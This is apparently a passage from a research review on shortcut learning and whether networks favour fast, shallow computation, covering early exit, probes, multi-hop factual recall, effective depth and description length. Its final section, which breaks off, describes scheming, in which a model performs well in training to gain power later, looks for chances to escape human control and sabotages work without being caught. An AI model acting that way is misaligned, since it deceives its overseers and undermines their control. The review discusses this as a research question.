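Early exit also creates a problem in language models that it doesn't create in image classifiers. Each new token draws on the activations of earlier tokens at every layer, so, as *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) explains, when a token skips the upper layers, the system has to fill in the missing activations. *River-LLM* (2026) identifies these missing activations as the main obstacle to letting each token exit at its own layer. A low rate of early exit in a working system may therefore reflect this engineering problem as much as answers that the model settles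 on in late layers.

### Shortcuts in surface words

In text classification, the shortcut is often a single word. One common task using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, is to tell nurses from professors. In the biased training set, everyone in one profession is a woman and everyone in the other is a man, so "she" and "he" predict the label perfectly. A linear probe trained on this set, using layer 4 of the small model Pythia-70M, got 63% right on test biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. The same kind of probe got 93% when gender and profession were also unrelated in its training data.

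Marks and colleagues used this task in 2024 to test SHIFT, a method for removing shortcuts from inside a model. SHIFT splits the activations into thousands of features and finds those that most affect the classifier, and a person then judges which of these are irrelevant to the task. Switching off the 55 features judged irrelevant, most of them related to gender, undid much of the shortcut's effect, and further training raised accuracy to 93%. Ten of the 55 come immediately after the embedding, which converts each token into its first activations, before any layer has combined information from different words.

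| Change | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 features off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 features after the embedding off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the later features off | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, new probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten embedding features account for most of the effect. The later features do almost as well on average accuracy, presumably because they carry much of the same information, but worst-group accuracy differs by nearly 14 points between the two sets.

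The method in the last row needs no feature analysis. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies, then fits a probe to layer 1, and it beats all three versions of SHIFT in the table. The same method does worse on layer 4, at only 86.5%. This may be because later layers extract gender from hints that remain in the text, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The layer-1 probe also identifies the profession, slightly better than the layer-4 probe trained on balanced data, so this result doesn't prove that the shortcut sits in the early layers and the core feature deeper in the model. With a different model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the deletion. The probes average the activations over the whole biography, so at the embedding they mostly detect which words occur. A nurse's biography presumably uses different words from a professor's,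 whatever the person's gender. The core feature was available as early as the shortcut, so Bias in Bios can't show whether shortcuts settle earlier than core features. It is also an easy test for SHIFT, whose main advantage over deleting words is that it might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of.

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured which layers make such words easiest to detect. They built sentences that mention a person's gender, race, religion or age, and trained probes to tell two groups apart, such as Christian and Muslim colleagues. When every sentence named the group, the probes were almost perfect at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base.

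Differences appeared when only 30% of the sentences named the group and the rest had random labels. The best layer was then layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, and the last layer was never the best. Hai and Li's explanation is that the signal lies in the wording, which is strongest in early layers.

The random labels limit how well any probe can do. The researchers scored probes by AUC, which depends on how a probe ranks pairs of sentences, one from each group. In 49% of such pairs (0.7 × 0.7), neither sentence names a group, so the ranking is a coin toss. Even a perfect probe therefore scores only

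0.51 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755

Choosing the best layer instead of the last raised AUC by 0.9 to 6 points. These gains measure differences in decodability and don't show that the model uses the word in that layer or stereotypes anyone. Three of the eight combinations also did best at a later layer.

### A first guess is not a shortcut

Common tokens at layer 1 and gendered words in biographies both reflect simple statistics, and both show up early. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a lens on layer 1 might show "the", but later layers replace this prediction with "New York City", so it does no harm. The biography classifier makes no such correction, and its answer follows "she" or "he" even when the profession indicates a different answer.

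Prediction depth excludes early guesses that later layers overturn, but it can be low both for a shortcut that lasts to the final layer and for a common word that the model predicted correctly from early on. A low average depth in a language model could therefore mean that the text contains many determiners and commas. To find shortcuts, researchers would need to compare tokens of similar frequency and include bias-conflicting examples, in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

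A default answer can also persist almost to the end of the model. Gupta and colleagues found that, on sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B ranked "positive" above "negative" on average until the last layer. If the final layers failed to correct this on a negative review, the error would look like an early decision, but it would come from a preference for one label rather than from any word in the review.

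Misleading cues in a prompt can also take effect in late layers. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Danny Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy on a sentence-comparison task peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the output. The early layers gave better answers than the full model, much as in Kaya and colleagues' image network with the planted trigger.

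## Factual shortcuts that skip the middle step in language models

A language model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in two ways. It can find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Or it can take a factual shortcut, going straight from the song to Yoko Ono because the song's title and her name often appear together in its training text. The shortcut has less serial depth, meaning fewer computations that must happen one after another, so it should be the clearest case for testing whether shortcut answers settle in earlier layers. Researchers have studied both routes, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the layers where their answers settle.

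### Two lookups in one pass

A question of this kind joins two facts:

e₁ → (r₁) → e₂ → (r₂) → e₃

Here e₁ is the head entity (Imagine), e₂ is the bridge entity (John Lennon) and e₃ is the answer (Yoko Ono). The relation r₁ is "performer" and r₂ is "spouse". The shortcut goes from e₁ to e₃ without passing through e₂.

If a model first writes "John Lennon", it can read the name back and start the second lookup from its first layer. Tests of latent recall instead require an immediate answer, so both lookups must fit into one pass through the model's layers.

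In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the two lookups through six models, using 82,020 questions built from the public database Wikidata. To remove shortcuts, they deleted the head entity or the first relation from each question and discarded the question if the model still gave the right answer. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may be answering without first identifying the performer. This filter removed 10 to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

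They then read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that copies the activations at one token and layer into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe the entity they represent. If activations from the end of "Imagine" make the model write about John Lennon, the bridge is decodable at that layer. They looked for the answer the same way at the last token of the question, "is". The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

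| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, at the head entity | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (found in 56% of cases) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (49%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (46%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (63%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (73%) | 13.5 (77%) |

On average, the bridge entity appeared first in every model, though by fewer than four layers in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B. The averages cover only the questions where Patchscopes found the entity, and it missed the bridge in a quarter to a half of the questions the models answered correctly. In those cases, Patchscopes may have failed to decode the bridge's name, or the model may have answered without using the bridge, despite the filtering.

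Information about the bridge also has to travel from the head entity to the end of the question. Biran and colleagues stopped the question's last token from drawing on the head entity's last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. With this and two other tests combined, they found signs of the transfer in 78 to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

### Running out of layers

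The same models often recalled each fact correctly on its own but failed to combine the two. Biran and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes identify the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this by "back-patching", which copies activations from a later layer into an earlier one at the same token, so that the model can process them with its earlier layers again. Depending on the model and the token, this could correct 32 to 66% of the errors.

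That range is an upper limit on what the method could fix in practice, because an error counted as fixable if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some successes could be luck. But in LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which is what we would expect if the lower layers hold facts that the upper ones lack. The timing evidence is weaker, because the bridge appeared later in failed cases than in correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

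*Back Attention* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the errors. In the model it examined, layers 7 to 20 built information about an entity, and layers 20 to 31 used that information to retrieve a related one. In failed two-step questions, information about the bridge reached the end of the question around layer 28, leaving few layers for another retrieval. The model then tended to answer with the bridge. Asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother, it might answer "Maria", the mother, instead of "Leopold".

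In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show with a controlled experiment how training can create this problem. They trained an 8-layer transformer on invented facts and on some two-step combinations of them. The model could answer new combinations if the second fact had been the second step of a combination in training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

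When the model recalled a single fact, the answer had formed by layer 5, and the layers above only converted it into an output. Training therefore did not teach those upper layers to look up the fact from a bridge entity. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, the model could use the same stored facts twice, and it succeeded on every type of test question.

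### Going straight to the answer

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, describe a shortcut as a single fact with a compound relation:

(e₁, r₁ → r₂, e₃)

A model could learn, for instance, that the next Olympic Games are in Asia without working out the continent from the host country. The stored answer stays correct as long as the underlying facts don't change, so an ordinary quiz can't reveal the shortcut.

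To look for the source of such shortcuts, Ju and colleagues took 3,000 chains of two to four facts and counted how often the head entity and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. Twitter and the United States, linked by the nationality of Twitter's chief executive, appeared together 35,435 times, while Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, linked by the head of state of Rivers's country, never did.

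These counts are rough. The paper lists 25,834 matches for Fanta and Atlanta, which seems far too many for a soft drink and may include words such as "fantasy". Two names can also appear in the same paragraph without any stated relation between them.

The researchers also looked inside GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They identified the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, by raising each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up its effect. They then compared the important neurons for the full question with those for its separate facts:

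O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

A low overlap O suggests that the model doesn't answer the full question by recalling the separate facts. The overlap was 2.9% when the head entity and answer appeared together more than ten times, and 3.4% when they did so less often than that. Asking the model to reason in writing raised these figures to 3.5% and 3.6%.

The differences are in the expected direction, but they are tiny. Most of the important neurons differed even for rare pairs, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that wording and grammar also affect which neurons are active. This evidence suggests shortcuts, but it can't establish which route the model took on a particular question.

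### Editing one fact exposes the skipped step

Knowledge editing changes a fact stored in a model without retraining the model from scratch. In Ju and colleagues' example, the host of the next Olympics changes from Japan to France. Asked for the host's continent, a model that looks up the country first should now answer "Europe", but a model that stored the continent directly will still answer "Asia", because the edit didn't change that association. After the edit, the question works like a bias-conflicting example, since the two routes lead to different answers.

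Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods to GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, then asked each edited question in three wordings. They attributed a failure to a shortcut if the model got every separate fact right after the edit but gave the old answer to the full question. This happened for at least one wording in 14.6 to 24.1% of cases, and for all three wordings in 9.2 to 11.9%. They summarise this as about 20% of failures, although these percentages are shares of all edited cases. The old answer returned more often when it appeared frequently with the head entity in text.

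But an old answer can survive an edit without any shortcut. The editing method ROME changes the model at one layer. When the model is asked for a single fact, its lookup may pass through that layer and return the new answer. In a two-step question, the second lookup may happen in higher layers, where the model could still find the old fact. It would then complete both steps and give the old answer. Ju and colleagues' test can't distinguish this from a direct association.

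The researchers also tried erasing the neurons behind suspected shortcuts, for pairs that appeared together more than ten times. In LLaMA-2 7B, the share of cases with an old answer fell from 29–32% to 21–25%, depending on the editing method. In GPT-J it fell by only 0.5 to 3.8 points. Even the larger drop doesn't show whether the model skipped the middle step, because the researchers chose neurons that supported the answer to the full question, and those would include neurons the model used to combine two facts.

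### Testing without shortcuts

Another way to study composition is to choose questions for which a shortcut is unlikely. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model could guess that from Johansson's name alone, since the actor and the country often appear in the same texts.

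The SOCRATES dataset excludes questions whose head entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. It also excludes questions a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match, such as inferring a person's nationality from their name. These exclusions left 7,232 questions. By the same standard, about 85% of an older dataset was open to shortcuts, so high scores on earlier tests are little evidence of composition.

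Success depended heavily on the type of bridge. The best models combined facts they knew in more than 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues could decode the bridge more often in the kinds of question that models answered well, which suggests that models recall countries on the way to an answer. A single average over both kinds of question would depend mostly on how many of each the dataset contained.

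These exclusions reduce the chance of a shortcut but can't eliminate it, because researchers rarely have a model's full training data. Invented facts give more control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught such facts to models, including GPT-4o, by further training, so that no text could have linked the head entity to the answer. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary pretraining, which is strong evidence that genuine composition happens.

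### Newer models compose more often

Two-step recall has improved since GPT-4. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-step questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%.

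The questions mostly join unrelated subjects, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided steps that a model can complete almost by reading, such as replacing "17th US president" with "Andrew Johnson". Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so its result depends on a workaround, and there is a small chance that the model still reasoned without showing it.

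Part of the improvement came from adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The extra tokens give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't add layers, so the longest chain of computations in a pass stays the same length. A shortage of serial depth was therefore not the only thing limiting these models' scores.

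Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They tested current versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning turned off. When the prompt supplied both facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-step question correctly. When the models had to recall the facts themselves, they answered only 37 to 64% of the questions correctly, even though they could recall each fact separately. The models' layers can evidently perform two steps in a row, so much of the difficulty must lie in retrieving facts from the weights at the right point.

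Detkov and colleagues removed chains that Wikidata connects directly, but names can appear together in many texts without a Wikidata link. This filter is a weaker safeguard than the one in SOCRATES, so the 37 to 64% may include some shortcuts.

Two-step answers are hard for smaller models even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and asked them about birth years. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

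Larger models are better at combining two steps they can complete separately, but the gains diminish with size. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often models that could complete both steps failed at the combination. On four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion.

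Better pretraining and new designs may help more. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) finds that models do better without written reasoning when their base versions predict text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. One such change may be looping, in which a model runs the same layers more than once. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped model could use a fact from its lower layers for the second lookup, as Zhang and colleagues' small model did.

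### Do shortcut answers settle earlier?

Most of this research identifies shortcuts from behaviour or from training text. Biran and colleagues discard questions that a model can answer when part of the question is missing, so their layer measurements cover only the remaining questions and have no shortcut group for comparison. Yang and colleagues exclude pairs that may have appeared together in training text, and Ju and colleagues look for old answers after an edit.

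Some studies sort answers by what happens inside the model. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) compares the activity of each fact's neurons during a two-step question with their activity when the model answers that fact alone. Much weaker activity during the two-step question suggests that the model didn't recall the fact. Correct answers fall into four groups, according to whether the model recalled both facts, only the first, only the second or neither. This defines a shortcut better than behaviour alone does, but it doesn't measure when the answer settled.

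Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate step in a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every example. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of the examples had either a strong signal for the intermediate step or almost none, so the two groups are fairly distinct.

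Their layer-by-layer curves show each answer emerging, but in their main analysis they don't test whether it settles sooner in the direct group. Comparing the two tasks by eye would not be enough, because one ends in a Spanish word and the other in a year. A model may also compute the director in a form the logit lens can't read, in which case the answer would look direct when it wasn't.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant layer measurements, made with Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at the head entity around layer 4.6 and the answer at the last token around layer 10.1, the same order that Biran and colleagues found. On four-step questions, the final answer first appeared around layer 4.2, before the first bridge at 5.6. The answer could not appear first if the model worked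 through the steps strictly in order.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a quick, approximate recall of likely answers, followed by selection in deeper layers. They suggest that a shortcut occurs when the model uses the early recall directly. Their interventions give this some support. In GPT-J, disturbing activations in shallow layers affected the answer more near the end of the question than at the head entity. In the stronger Llama 3 8B, disturbing them near the end had a much smaller effect.

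They didn't measure shortcuts separately, though. They define a shortcut as a case where the model answers the full question correctly but gets one of the separate facts wrong. Their experiments use three other groups: the model gets everything right, gets only the full question wrong, or gets both the full question and at least one fact wrong. Also, an answer that appears early hasn't necessarily settled.

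Combining numbers from different studies doesn't fill the gap. In Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers to single-fact questions reached the top rank around layer 15. Biran and colleagues found two-step answers in the same model around layer 14. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the model completes two lookups earlier than it completes one, but the studies used different questions, lenses and definitions of when an answer first appears.

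A direct comparison would need four steps.

1. Replace the activations at the end of "Imagine" with those from a song by another performer. If the answer changes to that performer's spouse, the model probably used the bridge. If it remains Yoko Ono, the model probably took a shortcut.
2. Match the two groups of questions by relation, length, the model's confidence and how common the answer is.
3. Measure prediction depth at the last token, using more than one lens.
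4. Repeat the measurement on single-fact questions, to find out how early one lookup can settle.

A shortcut that takes fewer sequential steps doesn't necessarily produce an answer in an earlier layer. A direct association could sit in a late layer, which is plausible given the results in *Back Attention*, where even single facts emerged from layers 20 to 31. Models also may not use later layers in proportion to the number of steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found no sign that they do so on factual questions, though its own tests with stories about family relations partly contradict that finding.

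Zhang and colleagues' small transformer would be a convenient place to start. Early in training, it answered its two-step training questions by rote, and it later learned to combine facts in a way that worked on new questions. The layer where the bridge appeared changed only during the early stage. One could compare memorised answers with composed ones by measuring the layer at which the answer settles on the same questions before and after the network learned to combine facts, although the later network would also have had more training.

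### Common pairs can explain the shortcut

Even if shortcut answers did settle earlier, the model need not have learned them for that reason. Whenever "United States" follows "Scarlett Johansson" in a text, training strengthens whatever helps the model predict the country from the name. A pair that appears thousands of times is reinforced thousands of times. The two-step route is reinforced much less often, because few texts connect an actor's birth year to the country that hosted the Olympics that year. The model's upper layers may also never have learned to look up the second fact.

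On this account, models take the direct route because training rewards it more often. That route would also take fewer steps, but only because a stated association needs one lookup and a chain needs two. Ju and colleagues found that shortcuts are stronger for common pairs, which fits this explanation. A preference for speed alone would not explain why a pair's frequency matters, though it could add to the effect.

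Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest another possible reason that models skip the middle step. For each task, they tested how well adding one fixed vector to the input's representation would produce the answer's representation. Tasks where this worked better showed less sign of the intermediate step, and the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Models may therefore answer directly when pretraining has already arranged inputs and answers so that one vector links them. But adding one vector is also a very short computation, so the correlation can't show whether the arrangement or the shortness of the computation is the cause.

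An experiment with invented facts could separate the effect of frequency from that of speed. Researchers would train a model on chains of two facts, state the direct link for some chains, and vary how often the model sees each direct link and how much practice it gets at combining facts. Frequency would be enough to explain the shortcut if the model composed its answers when direct links were rare and switched to using the links as they became common. It would not be enough if the model used the direct link even after far more practice at composing. The training would have to include worked examples of combining facts, as Zhang and colleagues' did, because models that learn invented facts only one at a time generally fail to combine them.

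## Does early resolution show a preference for fast computation?

A language model may skip the middle step because two names often appear together, without any preference for speed. An image network may likewise settle on an answer early because a white patch or grassy background is large, common or already familiar to it. Early answers are evidence of a speed bias only if we have a reason why the number of steps would affect training.

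### Settling early saves nothing

An answer that settles at layer 5 takes as long to compute as one that settles at layer 45, because an ordinary network runs every layer. The training loss depends only on the final scores, so it doesn't reward settling earlier. Weight decay, which many engineers add, penalises large weights regardless of how many steps the computation takes.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of proposals to penalise slow computation, makes a similar point about circuits of logic gates. A circuit uses every gate on every input, so its average running time is its size. A neural network of fixed depth works the same way, unlike a program that stops when it has an answer. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls speed in machine learning "more of a hard cap than a soft bias". The cap rules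 out a 60-step computation in a 50-layer network but doesn't favour a 5-step computation over a 45-step one.

A long computation can indirectly hurt performance if another step has to wait for its result. This may have happened in the language models that identified the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. But recognising the bird is the last step in a bird classifier, so a late result doesn't delay anything else.

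### How training could find short computations first

The best reply to this objection is that training may find short computations first even if nothing penalizes slow ones. A shortcut that takes one layer to compute needs only that layer to work, while a feature that takes five layers is useful only when all five work.

A toy calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network's output is the product of k weights, one per layer, and training has to raise the output to 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights. If every weight starts at 0.1, that product is 0.1 with two layers and 0.0001 with five, so the deeper computation starts learning roughly a thousand times more slowly. By the time it has made much progress, a shortcut may already classify most examples correctly and leave little error to learn from.

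Real networks have a smaller handicap. Residual connections and well-chosen starting weights keep the signal from shrinking this much, and many intermediate results, such as the outline of a beak, are useful before the network has learned the full computation. The argument applies best to computations whose parts are useless on their own.

A preference for fast computation also predicts that shortcuts take few steps, but those steps needn't happen in early layers. In a residual network, a one-step shortcut could be computed near the end, because the residual connections carry information from the input to later layers. The trigger in Kaya and colleagues' network was visually simple but took effect in late layers. So even if training does find short computations first, prediction depth is an unreliable way to detect them.

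### Minimal effective depth

The best-known evidence that training favours shallow solutions comes from Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*. They built on neural collapse, a pattern in which a trained classifier's last layers pull images of the same class into a tight cluster. At each layer i, they averaged the activations of each class to find its centre, μ_i(c), then assigned every training image to the nearest centre:

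ĥ_i(x) = the class c that minimises ‖f_i(x) − μ_i(c)‖

f_i(x) is the network's activations for image x at layer i. The network's effective depth is the first layer where this simple classifier's error is at most a chosen limit, ε. If no layer qualifies, the effective depth is the network's full depth. For example, if the errors at layers 1 to 5 are 40%, 15%, 4%, 1% and 0%, and ε is 2%, the effective depth is 4. Unlike prediction depth, effective depth is one number for a whole dataset and uses the true labels.

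Their "minimal depth hypothesis" is that each dataset has some depth L₀ such that any deeper network of the same design will separate the classes by about layer L₀ and keep them separated in later layers. They tested this on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, using plain networks whose main layers all had the same width. On CIFAR-10, in every network with at least eight hidden layers, the eighth layer and all later ones separated the training images almost perfectly. Across five sets of starting weights, effective depth barely changed as they added layers.

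Effective depth rose when some labels were replaced with random ones. In a ten-layer network trained on MNIST, with a limit of 1%, it rose from 5 with the correct labels to 10 when 2% were random. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2%, it rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. Networks therefore used more layers when the labels were harder to fit.

A 20-layer network finished separating the classes early, though it could have spread the work evenly over its layers. This doesn't show a preference for fast computation. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the depth they found isn't necessarily the lowest possible. They trained with weight decay, and their hypothesis describes what they observed without explaining the mechanism. Training may push every upper layer to cluster the classes because this helps the final classifier, in which case early separation would be a by-product.

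Galanti and colleagues did not test shortcuts. They treat low effective depth as a sign that a network will generalise well, while Murali and colleagues treat early answers as a possible warning of shortcuts. The two views are compatible because Galanti and colleagues tested networks on images like the training images. A network that classified birds by their backgrounds could have a low effective depth and still do well on such a test.

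### Deeper language models spread the work out

Follow-up work on classifiers has mostly extended the theory or applied it. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes fixing the layers beyond the effective depth in a preset symmetrical arrangement instead of training them freely. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies how depth changes the solution that training converges to, and reviews work linking depth to low-rank solutions, which use fewer independent directions. A bias toward such solutions could make a network look shallow even if training doesn't favor computations with fewer steps.

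Research on language models has found a different pattern. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and measured how much later computations changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B had a large effect on later layers. Layers in the second half depended much less on one another and mainly refined the prediction of the next token. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers matched best when they were the same fraction of the way through their models.

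Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5. They looked for the layer where the model switches from erasing features to strengthening existing ones. On a test of everyday language understanding, the switch came at layer 16 in a 28-layer model and layer 43 in a 64-layer one, or 61% and 69% of the way through. If training compressed the work into as few layers as possible, the switch in the larger model should have stayed near layer 16.

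"Effective depth" means different things in the two lines of research, so the results don't directly conflict. A fixed effective depth may also be specific to tasks such as image classification, where a network can fit every training label and extra layers then have little left to improve. A language model can never predict every next token, so another layer can nearly always reduce the loss a little.

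Neither team found that language models use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues compared questions with different numbers of steps, and Hu and colleagues compared everyday language with school and competition maths. Hu and colleagues' result is less certain because some of their measures were unstable. By one measure, a small reasoning model's effective depth was layer 1 for school maths and layer 24 for competition maths. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a language model uses fewer layers when an easier route is available.

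### What the other explanations predict

Shortcuts could settle early for at least four other reasons. More than one may apply, but each suggests a different way to weaken or reverse the network's preference.

| Explanation | Why the shortcut wins | What should favour the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Speed bias | It takes fewer steps | Making the core feature the shorter computation |
| Learning order | The network learns it first | Teaching the core feature first |
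| Availability | It stands out more in the input | Making the core feature larger or stronger |
| Description length | It takes less information to specify | Adding training data, if the core feature predicts better |
| Reuse | The network can already extract it | Pretraining on the core feature |

Availability has the most direct support. Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on the more available of two features when each gave the right label 90% of the time. Learning order also explains part of how strongly a network represents a feature. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap between how strongly networks represented the easy and hard features, but didn't close it.

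The reuse explanation predicts that a network could favour a feature that takes many layers to compute if the network already learned to compute it in pretraining. For example, an ImageNet network may recognise a dog's face more readily than a simple texture that was not useful in pretraining, even though the face takes more layers. A bias towards fast computation predicts that the network would recognise the texture more readily.

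### Description length and the amount of data

The description-length explanation has recently gained a quantitative test. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest message that would let someone reconstruct the training labels from the inputs. The message describes a model, then corrects its errors. For N examples, its expected length is

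total = L(p) + N · c(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p, and c(p) is the average number of bits needed to encode each label using that model. A better predictor has a lower c(p).

As a made-up example, suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a bird rule takes 2,100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label. The bird rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but 0.4 fewer bits per label, so it gives the shorter total message once there are more than 5,000 examples. With fewer examples, the background shortcut is the better choice by this standard.

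Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, where the label depended on the size of the number. Colour was a simple but unreliable shortcut. In some versions, a watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, but using it meant learning many arbitrary patterns. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from colour to the digit in one setting and from the digit to the watermark in the other. More data can therefore stop networks from using one shortcut or lead them to use another. Across the tests, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

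This is impressive evidence that networks weigh how hard a feature is to learn against how well it predicts. It is weaker evidence against a speed bias, because of how L(p) is measured. L(p) adds up the extra errors that networks trained on increasing amounts of data make before they learn the feature. A feature therefore counts as "simple" if networks learn it from few examples. If networks learn short computations from fewer examples, L(p) already includes that advantage.

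A switch between features as the data grow doesn't rule out a speed bias either, because any fixed penalty, including one on the number of computation steps, would matter less as the better feature's advantage accumulated over more examples. The theory also fits the reuse explanation, since Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of a complex feature.

### An experiment that would separate them

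A decisive experiment would use two features that match in predictivity, availability and description length but differ in serial depth. Ordinary shortcuts don't allow this comparison. A coloured patch, for example, is usually quick to compute, easy to see and simple to describe, so less natural features would work better.

The first could be a lookup. Each input contains one of many small patterns, and the network has to memorise an arbitrary label for each one. This takes few steps but a lot of information. The second could be a short rule that the network has to apply repeatedly, such as following a chain of arrows from box to box and reading the colour at the end. This takes several steps but little information.

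1. Give both features the same area and contrast, and make both predict every training label.
2. Adjust the number of patterns until the lookup and the rule have the same description length.
3. Train networks from random weights, then test them on inputs where the two features disagree.
4. Train a second set with a penalty for wrong answers at early exits, which puts a real price on late answers.

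If networks have a speed bias, the first set should follow the lookup. If only description length matters, they should not consistently follow one feature over the other. The second set checks whether the experiment is sensitive enough. If even directly penalizing late answers doesn't move networks towards the lookup, the experiment can't detect a weaker preference.

The second step, matching the features, is the hardest. Marty and colleagues' measure would match them by the number of examples needed to learn them, which could remove the effect the experiment is looking for. It would be better to run the experiment twice, matching the features first by that measure and then by the number of bits in the lookup table and in a short program for the rule. If the lookup won only in the second version, shallow features would have an advantage because networks learn them from less data. If it won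 in both, that would suggest the number of computational steps also matters for some other reason.

The choice of network also matters, because each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so the network may have to learn a rule five times to apply it five times. A looped network reuses one set of weights, so researchers could add steps without making the description much longer.

No published study seems to control for all of this. Hermann and colleagues found that networks prefer a feature hidden behind fewer layers of processing, but the deeper feature was probably also harder to describe and slower to learn. Vadakkeveeetil Sreelatha and colleagues compare features of different rank, so their theory doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps. LaBonte and Muthukumar come closest to holding depth fixed, and their XOR example shows that a network can prefer a shortcut that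 isn't faster to compute.

### The speed argument about scheming

A preference for fast computation matters to some AI safety researchers because it might discourage scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that just aims to do the task can start on it straight away, while a schemer first has to work out that doing well in training serves its own goal and also check for chances to escape human control. If it sabotages work in the meantime, it must also work out how to avoid getting caught.

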